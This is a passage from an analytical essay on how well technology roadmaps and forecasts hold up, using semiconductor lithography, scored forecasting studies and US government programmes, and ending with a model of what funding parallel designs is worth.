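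By the time of ITRS's *Lithography* (2015), these generations were in production or about to be, and the group was planning smaller ones. *Lithography* reported that manufacturers had already chosen quadruple patterning for half pitches of 14 to 20 nm in 2017. For 2019, it listed quadruple patterning, EUV and directed self-assembly, in which polymers arrange themselves into patterns. Manufacturers later used the first two.

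### Why the industry dropped 157 nm light

Ordinary lens glass absorbs 157 nm light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, one of the few suitable materials that transmit it. An early article in Semiconductor Digest argued that the industry needed the shorter wavelength to fill a gap at the 100 nm generation. It added that almost no chipmaker had considered 157 nm a year earlier, because nobody could make big enough calcium fluoride crystals of good enough quality.

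Crystal makers were overcoming those problems when a new one appeared. Some crystals split light into two rays that travel at slightly different speeds, an effect called birefringence, which blurs the image. Engineers had blamed it on stress in the crystal and expected better crystals to fix it. According to the University of Kiel's *CaF2 Lenses*, John Burnett of NIST, the US standards institute, told the industry otherwise at a symposium on 157 nm lithography in May 2001. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Burnett, Levine and Shirley, explains that the effect is intrinsic to the material, so even a perfect crystal has it.

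Lens designers could cancel most of the effect by combining crystals cut in different directions. But according to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), a crystal took about three months to make, and the change set the programme back six to twelve months. Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004 to start production in 2007. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's lithography equipment development, concluded that the machines, the masks and the thin films that keep dust off the masks would all be late. Silverman said Intel had "wanted to use [157 nm] very badly," but the company dropped it in May 2003.

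Others disagreed. Schott, a German lens-material maker, promised suitable crystals by 2007, and IBM and Texas Instruments still publicly supported 157 nm. Japan's Selete consortium was still leading development of the technology in August 2004, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004). By then toolmakers had spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In the 2005 edition, the working group wrote that it no longer expected anyone to use 157 nm light, so the technology counts as displaced.

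### Water under the lens

Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, recounts the technology's history from the perspective of his employer, ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines. Microscope makers had used liquid under lenses for centuries, and IBM had described the idea for lithography in the 1980s. The idea came up again in December 2001, at a conference about the problems with 157 nm lithography. Jan Mulkens, an ASML researcher who attended, saw that water could extend the use of 193 nm light and that chipmakers could keep their existing masks and resists.

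Many engineers doubted that water belonged in such a precise lithography machine, because bubbles could distort the image and stray droplets could react with the resist. ASML's prototype produced its first convincing images in autumn 2003, and the company's engineers later controlled the water with a ring around the last lens.

In January 2004 the industry consortium International Sematech held a forum in Los Angeles to compare the lithography candidates. Hogan reports in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* that more than 350 people from 120 companies attended. They picked 193 nm immersion as the most likely method for 2007 and 2009. IEEE Spectrum (2004) counted seven main contenders and called the choice conservative because immersion required much smaller factory changes than its rivals, though some of those might last longer.

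ASML launched its first immersion machine for volume production in 2006, with an NA of 1.2. By the formula, that was already enough to print finer lines than 157 nm light in gas. *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005) attributes the 157 nm programme's defeat partly to how quickly immersion developed, since it had been only a potential concept in early 2002. Existing equipment gave 193 nm light an advantage of the kind Arthur described, but immersion also printed finer lines, so this is hard to call lock-in to an inferior design.

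The working group then made a similar mistake with immersion liquids. In 2005 its second choice for both the 45 and 32 nm generations was immersion in liquids that slow light more than water does. Rothschild reports that the best transparent liquids slowed light by a factor of only about 1.65. That would have cut the smallest half pitch from 36 to about 31 nm, too little to justify the investment. Rothschild concluded from both episodes that extrapolating from the latest success is risky, since shorter wavelengths had worked until 157 nm and immersion had worked until engineers looked for a better liquid than water.

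### Double and quadruple patterning

The formula gives the minimum spacing between lines in a single exposure, but a factory can make a denser pattern in several steps. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres.

Another version needs only one exposure for the dense lines:

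1. The factory prints lines with wide gaps between them.
2. It coats the sides of each line with a thin film.
3. It removes the original lines and leaves the films standing, so that each line has become two.
4. It etches the pattern of the films into the layer below.

Doubling the lines twice gives four for each original one. In practice, water immersion reaches a half pitch of about 40 nm in one exposure, so doubling reaches 20 nm and quadrupling 10 nm. In 2009 the working group estimated that, for a critical layer at 45 nm, double patterning cost about twice as much as a single exposure.

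In 2005 the group had mentioned splitting a pattern between two masks, but only as research, and it expected EUV to be the main method at 32 nm. Two years later it put double patterning first. Rothschild, who warned against extrapolating, was also too cautious about multiple patterning. He thought that using more of it to get below 23 nm would run into severe practical limits. Five years later the working group reported that quadruple patterning was already in use.

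### EUV arrives late

EUV light is hard to use because nearly everything absorbs it, including air. The machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each of which reflects only about 65% of it. Neisser (2017), in *Patterning roadmap*, counts at least ten mirrors between the light source and the wafer, so only a little more than 1% of the light arrives. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, or each wafer takes too long to expose.

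Expectations for EUV changed several times.

| Date of forecast | When EUV would enter production |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Possibly the 65 nm generation, in 2007 |
| February 2004 | 2009, or 2012 if the industry adopted immersion first |
| 2005 | Most likely the 32 nm generation, in 2013 |
| 2007 | Most likely the 22 nm generation, in 2016 |
| 2011 | First use in 2012, production in 2014 |
| 2015 | 2018 |

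Neisser and Wurm, two researchers at the Sematech consortium, made the 2011 forecast and reviewed it in *ITRS lithography roadmap* (2015). They blamed the delay on a light source that was too weak and machines that were too often out of service. The best source they described gave 80 watts, and the machine was available 51% of the time. Reaching 75 wafers an hour, enough to make the machines cheaper to use than multiple patterning, would take about 125 watts and a resist roughly twice as sensitive as those available. Output had to rise three- or fourfold. Immersion machines exposed 200 wafers an hour in 2010.

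Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 2018 and 2019, about a decade after the date IEEE Spectrum reported. Intel planned in 2003 to use EUV for its 2009 generation but first sold chips made with it in 2023. At 32 and 22 nm, chipmakers used multiple patterning instead of EUV. If the goal was a working successor to optical lithography, EUV counts as late.

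EUV is now the standard way to print the finest layers of advanced processors, and memory makers use it too. *Lithography* (2022), from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to ITRS, reported that more than 100 EUV machines were operating by the end of 2021. It forecast that a version with an NA of 0.55, which can print finer lines, would reach chipmakers in 2024. ASML began shipping the first one to Intel at the end of 2023. ASML is still the only commercial supplier of EUV machines in 2026. Export controls keep them out of China, where chipmakers have relied on immersion and multiple patterning for their most advanced products.

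By 2003, the working group had removed two of the six non-optical methods on the 2001 list, and by 2005 it had removed two more, including electron projection. Maskless lithography stayed on the list, but in 2015 the group found that it had fallen further behind manufacturers' needs. Of the six, only EUV has become a mainstream production method.

### Bigger wafers and smaller memory cells

The 2001 edition also included larger wafers. The standard diameter was moving to 300 mm, and the working group's tables showed 450 mm wafers from 2013. In 2003 the group moved that date to 2012. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so a factory would get more chips from each wafer.

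Lithography benefits less than other steps from larger wafers, because the machine exposes a wafer one small field at a time and a larger wafer takes longer. The 2001 edition warned that lithography's share of wafer cost might rise with the move to 300 mm. For 450 mm, toolmakers would also have had to redesign most of their machines. In 2009 the group still listed 450 mm equipment among its difficult challenges. ASML suspended its work on 450 mm machines in 2013, and leading factories still use 300 mm wafers in 2026, so this case counts as abandoned.

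In 2009 the working group expected flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards, to lead the industry in shrinking features, from a half pitch of 38 nm that year to 8 nm in 2022. Very small flash cells work poorly, so manufacturers instead made the cells bigger and stacked them in layers. Neisser reported in 2017 that they were stacking at least 24 layers. The 8 nm forecast was wrong, but stacking achieved its purpose of putting more data on each chip, without finer lithography.

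### What the roadmap was good for

The strongest evidence in the roadmap's favour is how well it forecast sizes. In 2001 the working group expected memory chips to reach 45 nm in 2010, and the industry was manufacturing at 45 nm that year. Flash reached 32 nm in 2010, three years before the roadmap's date for that generation. The group expected 22 nm in 2016, and the 2015 edition gives 24 nm for that year's memory chips and 22 nm for those of 2017. The 22 nm forecast was about a year out after fifteen years, although the method it relied on was wrong.

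One reason may be that the targets were partly self-fulfilling. A new generation needs machines, masks and resists from different companies, and none of them is useful without the others. The 2001 edition specified that all three had to be ready a year before production, with development versions two or three years before. A resist maker that believed the date had a reason to invest, because it expected the mask makers to be ready too. Competition also helped, since no chipmaker wanted to miss a published date. Neisser and Wurm noted that the industry usually moved faster than its roadmap.

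It is hard to know how much of the pace the roadmap caused. In 1965, decades before the first edition, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and companies would have raced each other without a shared plan. There is also no comparable chip industry that worked without a roadmap to measure against. The roadmap's power to make its own predictions come true was limited, because shared belief in a date could not remove birefringence from calcium fluoride or make an EUV source brighter.

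Neisser, who worked on the roadmap, defends it as a way for the many chipmakers to tell their even more numerous suppliers what they would need. The roadmap also listed several methods for each generation and charted when the industry should narrow them down, much as Garcia and Bray recommend. In the 2001, 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009 editions, the working group warned that the industry had limited means to develop several options fully at once.

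In 2001 the roadmap listed several options for 45 nm, but this did not help because immersion lithography, the eventual winner, was not among them. Regular revisions did more to limit the damage, because they let the group add immersion in 2003, while the decision was still open. The roadmap was also not binding, so Intel could drop 157 nm when its own schedule required it, whereas partners in a publicly funded programme might have needed permission. How much these misses count in an overall tally depends on whether one judges the roadmap by the method it recommended or by the feature size that manufacturers reached.

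The chip industry now has less need for a public plan. Neisser writes that mergers left only a few companies at the leading edge, and that a company like Intel could talk directly to its key suppliers. Producers lost interest in contributing to an industry-wide roadmap. The successor, IRDS, starts with what computer users will need and works back to the chips. Neisser expects its readers to include universities, governments and companies that design chips but do not make them.

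## Studies that count the errors, 2002–2026

The chip industry's forecasters predicted, to within about a year, when a chip's finest lines would reach a given size, but they were wrong about how factories would print them. Researchers who have scored many old forecasts have mostly checked whether something arrived and whether it was on time, rather than how it was achieved. They report accuracy from under 10% to over 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in scoring method.

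### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to grade each one on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for an absurd one. An item counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

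The panel's favourites included the spread of computers in business and television broadcasts from satellites directly to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. He attributes this to the fact that computing and communication equipment was already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that the trend would continue.

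It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred items were. It is, however, only about half what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. That remark is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser points to their second list, of 25 less likely possibilities, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one. Those odds imply a probability of 83%, so Kahn and Wiener presumably thought the first hundred were more likely than that.

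### The BryceTech studies

The largest counts come from the Tauri Group, an American analytics firm. For a 2012 Pentagon study, its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), a journal article from the same line of work, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method used and how far ahead the forecast looked affected its accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods that extend numerical trends were best at predicting when.

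Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, among them UN population projections, NASA planning studies and Kahn and Wiener's book, and could verify the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003.

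| Type of forecast | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 152 of 435 | 35% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |
| From numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| From expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Experts did badly in the last row, but 60 of its 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The result also depends on the scoring rule, under which Kahn and Wiener succeeded in 12 of 32 cases (38%), although those 32 were not a sample of Albright's hundred and covered subjects other than technology.

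Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was disappointed with it. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. Mullins marked a 1975 forecast of the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had them in 1972. A forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990 also failed, because the share had reached 55% in 1985. Most readers would call that forecast nearly right, since the true figure for 1990 was 58.5%.

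Muehlhauser concludes more broadly that old long-range forecasts provide very little evidence about how accurate such forecasting can be. Many are too vague to check. One from 1964 gave a date range of 1972 to 1988 for "reliable weather forecasts" without defining "reliable." Few include the forecaster's confidence level, and there is usually no simpler method to compare them with. A forecaster can also score well by predicting only what everyone expects.

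### Military forecasts from the 1990s

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more favourable result. In the 1990s several authors had described the weapons and equipment they expected armies to have by 2020. Ten military technologists rated the accuracy of these forecasts at 76% on average. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) reported an average of 87% for forecasts about information, such as sensing, command systems and electronic warfare, and 65% for those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, a gap in the same direction as Albright's.

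The 76% is an average degree of truth, while Albright's 45% is the share of forecasts that passed a test, so the two figures are not comparable. If the judges had rated half the forecasts completely true and the other half 52% true, the average would also be 76%. The figure rose to 89% on a looser measure that gave credit to forecasts that had not come true but had shown real progress. Kott and Perconti (2025) returned to the question in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* and put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Kott had been chief scientist and Perconti director of the US Army Research Laboratory, so both had spent years using such forecasts to plan research.

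### The dispute over near misses

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to score people who were not famous for having been right about the future. By his count, Asimov and Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right and Heinlein about a third. He thought this was respectable for casual guesses, and argued that forecasts about AI made with more care should therefore be taken seriously.

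Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, disagreed with Karnofsky's scoring in 2022. Arb Research had sorted the predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous ones and near misses. Karnofsky left out the whole middle group, while Luu left out only the ambiguous ones and counted near misses as wrong. If a writer made 20 predictions, with 8 clearly right, 8 clearly wrong and 4 near misses, Karnofsky's rule gives 8 out of 16, or 50%, and Luu's gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. Luu also objected that some of the predictions marked right only said that something "may well" happen.

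Luu had done his own count of correct predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among the rest, the best was right 10% of the time, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who claims 86% accuracy, scored 7%. Luu acknowledges that the three novelists did considerably better, even under his stricter rule. He found more accurate forecasts among people with deep knowledge of their field, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but he picked those examples from memory and warns that this could bias the comparison.

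### Accurate forecasts and wrong architectures

One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". That forecast would have been right whichever of these technologies came to dominate. But a telephone company deciding whether to spend its whole budget on satellites would have needed to know that light pipes, now called optical fibres, would carry most of the traffic.

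Kott suggests why a trend can be easy to predict even when the technology behind it is not. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and a different one takes over. Together, their curves form a fairly smooth line. For example, the computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy rose steadily through the age of mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and transistors. Someone who extended that line in 1940 would have been roughly right about computers in 1970, but a plan that specified vacuum tubes would have failed. Kott also argues that the line would flatten without these replacements. If so, forecasts about information technology can score highly while architectures change often, and their high scores may even depend on those changes.

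In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting carbon emissions.

None of these studies recorded whether the forecaster had named the right architecture, so their scores cannot show how often roadmaps choose the wrong one. Klein's count of engine changes in post-war weapon projects comes closer, but it covers components rather than architectures.

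### Evidence from whole programmes

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, assessed six large American programmes with commercial aims. They judged that only the communications satellite programme had met its objectives and been worth the money. Solar cells had made good progress before the budget cuts, and they regarded the other four as failures. Applying the four labels used for the water ministry's plan to the same six programmes gives different results.

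| Programme | Label | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Communications satellites | Held | Operators adopted the type of high orbit that NASA had tested |
| Solar cells | Late | Silicon panels reached the price set for 1986 around 2010 |
| Space shuttle | Displaced | Rockets with boosters that land upright now provide the frequent launches NASA had promised |
| Supersonic airliner | Abandoned | Congress ended the funding in 1971 |
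| Synthetic fuel from coal | Abandoned | The government closed the programme in the mid-1980s, when oil was cheap |
| Clinch River breeder | Abandoned | Uranium stayed cheap and the reactor was never finished |

Five of the six programmes had disappointed by 1991, but a rival architecture has displaced only one. The three abandoned programmes failed mainly because nobody needed the product at its price. Cohen and Noll also chose large programmes, several of them already notorious, so their sample cannot show how ordinary programmes turn out.

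*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) avoided that problem by choosing programmes by date. The study, by the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, identified 18 programmes that DARPA had started in the 1991 fiscal year and followed each one. Ten years had usually been long enough for a project to succeed or fail, and the records still existed. The study left out one anti-drug project that had moved to the Justice Department.

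Twelve of the 18 DARPA programmes (67%) had passed a product to the armed forces, while the researchers had expected about 25%. Nine of the programmes had an easier task, either because they were meant to put a finished technology into existing equipment or because companies shared the cost. Five of the other nine (56%) had passed on a product. Both samples are small. If the 18 were a random sample of DARPA's work, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%.

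Richardson counted a product as a success if the armed forces used it or a major development programme adopted it, even though such a programme could later be cancelled. The failures often had causes other than poor design. One project made diamond layers for cooling electronics and cut their price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the armed forces did not use them because they would have had to redesign equipment that already worked well enough. DARPA paid for the study, although the method left little room to choose flattering cases.

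### The tally of cases

Fourteen commitments from the earlier history can be sorted in the same way.

| Outcome | Commitments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Wartime uranium enrichment by several methods; light-water reactors; TCP/IP as a military standard; American digital television | 4 |
| Late | Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1 |
| Displaced | Plutonium gun; Fifth Generation computers; OSI; Japan's MUSE television; Europe's HD-MAC television; automated highway; 157 nm lithography | 7 |
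| Abandoned | Clinch River breeder; 450 mm wafers | 2 |

Seven of the 14 chosen architectures lost to a different one. A few classifications are debatable. Counting the Fifth Generation project as held would lower the number displaced to six, and counting Clinch River as displaced would raise it to eight. The cases are also not fully independent, since digital television displaced both MUSE and HD-MAC.

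A more serious problem is that these are cases somebody thought worth writing about. A standard that works as planned soon goes unnoticed, while a failed one attracts audits, newspaper articles and books.

### Correcting for famous failures

Suppose the historical record contains ten choices of architecture, rivals displaced seven of them, and historians are four times as likely to write about a displaced choice as about one that held. Correcting for this means counting each of the three recorded successes four times, for a total of twelve. The true share of displaced choices is then 7 out of 19, or about 37%, compared with 70% in the record.

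The same correction applies to the fourteen cases if abandoned plans get as much attention as displaced ones and late plans get as little as successful ones.

| How much more often failures enter the record | Ten invented cases | The fourteen real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 70% | 50% |
| Twice as often | 54% | 37% |
| Four times as often | 37% | 24% |
| Eight times as often | 23% | 14% |

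Nobody has measured which row is right. Richardson's study comes closest. Its initial list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s, compiled before the follow-up of the 1991 programmes, contained only half of the successes that the follow-up found. If every failure had been remembered, failures would have been twice as likely as successes to enter the record. But DARPA kept poor records of everything and may have forgotten its failures too.

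The tally could also understate the failure rate. Agencies advertise their successes, and a small project that fails may leave only a line in an old budget. If successes were twice as likely as failures to enter the record, 7 recorded failures in 10 would mean a true failure rate of 82%. Such undercounting seems less likely for programmes as large as the ones in the tally, because auditors and journalists usually notice when a government loses that much money.

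### A range and a time limit

When a plan commits to one architecture before anyone has shown that it works at the intended scale, a reasonable estimate is a 20% to 50% chance that another architecture will displace it within about ten years. The upper end is the failure rate in the recorded cases, without correction. The lower end assumes that failures are somewhat more than four times as likely as successes to be recorded. One third of DARPA's 1991 programmes did not reach the armed forces, which falls inside this range, but that figure measures something different and should not add much confidence to the estimate.

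The evidence for this range is too weak to support a choice between 25% and 40%. It rests on fourteen cases chosen because they are well documented, labels that involve judgement, and a guessed correction factor. It also reveals little about an architecture already in wide use, as TCP/IP was when the Pentagon gave up on replacing it. The risk for such an architecture is probably lower, at least at first.

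A decade is a sensible period because the seven displaced architectures lost official backing, or got an official replacement, between about one and eleven years after the commitment. The plutonium gun lasted about a year, 157 nm light about two, OSI six as a federal standard, HD-MAC and the automated highway seven each, and the Fifth Generation project ten. Japan's digital replacement for MUSE arrived eleven years after the first daily MUSE broadcasts.

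Many decisions, including most laws and budgets, have a horizon of less than ten years. If the risk of displacement is the same every year, a 30% risk over ten years means a risk of about 16% over five. The chance of surviving the decade is 70%, so the chance of surviving each five-year half is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%.

| Risk over ten years | Over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
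| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% |

The assumption of an even risk is doubtful. Only two of the seven displacements happened within five years, while an even risk would suggest about four. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. It may also reflect the dates used, which record when officials acted. In MUSE's case, that was years after digital designs had proved better.

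## Which warning signs separate the failures from the successes

The range of 20% to 50% describes an average plan, but a sponsor has to judge one plan in particular. The cases suggest six possible warning signs:

1. The body that promotes the design also judges it, as the automated highway consortium did.
2. The design needs special equipment that must stay ahead of an ordinary product doing the same job. ICOT's inference machines had to outrun cheap workstations.
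3. Every milestone depends on one unproved component, such as the calcium fluoride lenses for 157 nm lithography.
4. The planners know the design that later wins but mark it down on their chosen measure. Carnegie Mellon's "free agents" did badly on traffic flow.
5. A fixed date for a demonstration drives the work, as Congress's 1997 deadline drove the automated highway.
6. The sponsor funds no rival design and has no rule for when to stop, as with Europe's HD-MAC television.

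A warning sign is useful only if the successes lacked it. Anyone who studies only failures will find signs like these, because most projects have a keen promoter, a deadline and a weak part. Of the fourteen commitments in the tally, nine failed, either because a rival displaced the design or because nobody met the goal. The other five reached their goals, counting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which was late.

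| Sign | Among the nine failures | Among the five successes | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter is also judge | 5: plutonium gun, Fifth Generation, MUSE, automated highway, Clinch River | 3: uranium enrichment, light-water reactors, TCP/IP | Yes |
| Special equipment must outrun an ordinary product | 4: Fifth Generation, 157 nm, Clinch River, 450 mm wafers | 2: light-water reactors, EUV | Partly |
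| One unproved component | 2: plutonium gun, 157 nm | 1: EUV | Yes |
| Eventual winner known but marked down | 5: plutonium gun, OSI, MUSE, HD-MAC, automated highway | None, by definition | No |
| Fixed demonstration date | 4: plutonium gun, Fifth Generation, automated highway, Clinch River | 1: uranium enrichment | Yes |
| No funded rival and no stopping rule | 4: Fifth Generation, MUSE, HD-MAC, Clinch River | 0 | Yes |

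### Signs that the successes shared

Promoters judged their own designs in five of the nine failures and three of the five successes, so self-assessment does not separate the two groups. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and assessed light-water reactors, and the Defense Department paid for TCP/IP before making it a standard. Outside review may still be worth having, since it costs little and the Transportation Research Board urged the transport department to seek it for all its major research programmes.

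Special equipment had to stay ahead of an ordinary product in four of the nine failures and two of the five successes, again about the same share. The size of the expected advantage seems to matter more. In the best case, 157 nm light would have cut the smallest half pitch by only about a fifth, and engineers matched that by putting water under the lens of an existing machine. EUV was expected to cut it by more than two thirds. Rival methods could match that only by printing each layer in several steps, so EUV was still worth having when it arrived years late.

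Dependence on one unproved component was also about as common in the successes as in the failures. Planners could see that a component was unproved but not whether engineers could fix it. In 2000, engineers seemed likely to solve both the flaws in calcium fluoride and the weakness of EUV light sources with time, but they solved only the light source problem.

A low score for the technology that eventually wins is a warning sign only in hindsight, because every plan gives low scores to some known rivals and planners cannot tell which of them will win. Some low scores are correct, as when the Manhattan Project cancelled the centrifuge because it needed a bomb by 1945.

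### The two signs that remain

Four of the nine failures and one of the five successes had a fixed demonstration date. If dates had nothing to do with the outcome, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 38% of the time. The effect of a date depends on how the sponsor responds to it. The automated highway consortium put on its 1997 show with time and money it needed for comparing designs, whereas General Groves responded to the war by paying for more designs.

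Repeated changes to the plan are a related warning sign, but they appear only after work has begun. *Best practices to prevent the federal government from blowing its technology budget* (2021) summarises a study by Dwaipayan Roy, Anant Mishra and Kingshuk Sinha of 240 US federal technology programmes. Agencies often reset a programme's official budget, schedule and scope, which can hide an overrun, and Roy suggests treating each reset as an early warning. The study examined how programmes were carried out, not how their architectures were chosen. In the cases here, both failures and successes had resets, since the estimated cost of Clinch River kept rising and the date for EUV kept slipping.

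The lack of both a rival and a stopping rule is the only sign that appears in several failures and no success. It appears in four of the nine failures and none of the five successes, but if it had nothing to do with the outcome, all four cases would still be failures about one time in eight. Two of the entries are also debatable. The American government paid for some smaller-scale work on other types of breeder, which could count as a rival. ARPA backed only one successor to its old network protocol, so it could count as having no rival, although the standards bureau was working on TP-4. If both judgements were reversed, the sign would appear in three of the nine failures and one of the five successes, which is little difference. Even as the table stands, the other five failures did not show the sign, including the automated highway, which had rival designs.

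Fourteen cases therefore provide only weak support for funding a rival. The stronger argument is mathematical.

### What a second route is worth

Suppose a goal is worth $100 million and a sponsor can try two designs, each with an even chance of working. If the results are independent, both fail a quarter of the time, so at least one succeeds 75% of the time. The second design raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth $25 million, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that. A third design would add 12.5 percentage points and a fourth about 6, so each additional design is worth half as much as the one before.

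If each design works with probability p, a second design adds p × (1 − p) to the chance of success. When p is 90%, it adds only 9 percentage points, so a confident sponsor sees little reason to pay for it. But sponsors may be overconfident. If success is worth $100 million and the true p is 50%, a sponsor who believes it is 90% will value the second design at $9 million instead of $25 million.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes a fuller model of parallel development that Nelson published in 1961. In the model, an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and tests then show whether the design is easy or hard to finish. There is a 40% chance that a design is easy, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. A hard design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes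 at the same time and finishes an easy design if it finds one.

| Prototypes | Average cost | Average time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Building two prototypes costs less overall, on average, than building one, even before counting the time saved. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. When the time saved is also given a dollar value, three prototypes are best.

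Scherer points out that Nelson left out trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype, scrap it if it turned out to be hard, and try again, up to three times. That would cost $80.4 million on average but take 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once would cost $7.6 million more but finish about 15 months sooner, so the air force should build them one at a time only if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $0.5 million.

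A mix of parallel and sequential attempts often works best. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings $25,000 a year. The best single round has 108 attempts and a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, the sponsor can plan up to 174 attempts, for an 83% chance of success, and cancel the second round if the first succeeds. Two rounds are much more profitable than one, but a third or fourth adds little.

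These models assume that the sponsor needs only one success. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that the Manhattan Project gained more than a single success from its parallel approaches, because its leaders added a new enrichment method late and used the methods in combination. In 1942 James Conant warned that if they dropped a method early, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

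Like the Manhattan Project, the first ballistic missile projects combined parallel trials with trial and error, according to a paper co-written by Lenfle and quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). The paper also reports that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project worked, because their profession teaches them to control a project in planned phases. That may be one reason sponsors so often fund a single design.

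### Routes that fail together

The 75% figure depends on the two designs failing for different reasons. If they share a weakness, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the second design adds less.

| How often both designs work | Chance that at least one works | Most the second is worth, for a $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 75% | $25 million |
| 40% (similar) | 60% | $10 million |
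| 50% (same weakness) | 50% | Nothing |

ICOT could use its five parallel machines to find the fastest arrangement of processors, but all five would lose if ordinary computers overtook special hardware. The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb were much less alike. Its enrichment methods relied on different physical effects, and plutonium was a backup in case they all failed.

A pair of designs can also be worth more than an independent pair if one is more likely to work when the other fails. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem. If one of two designs must be right and nobody knows which, trying both guarantees success.

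A sponsor cannot rely on competition to produce different designs. Dasgupta and Maskin show that rivals in a winner-takes-all race choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two firms follow the same route, which has an even chance of working for both, and each collects half the prize on average if it works. Each can expect 25% of the prize. If one firm switches to an equally promising independent route, the chance that somebody succeeds rises by 25 points, but each firm's expected share rises by only 12.5 points. The firm that switches pays the full cost of leaving the familiar route, and its rival gets half the benefit. In the American television contest, General Instrument submitted a digital system when its rivals had not, but within about a year the other American teams had gone digital too.

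### Stopping and reversing

A rival option is of little use if the sponsor is unwilling to drop its first choice. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined the political pressures on officials who had to continue, redirect or end six federal programmes. In an interview with Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that a programme fails when its sponsor learns that the technology probably will not work and continues anyway. She did not count making no money as failure, because the sponsor is paying to find out whether the technology will work. By that standard, four of the six programmes failed.

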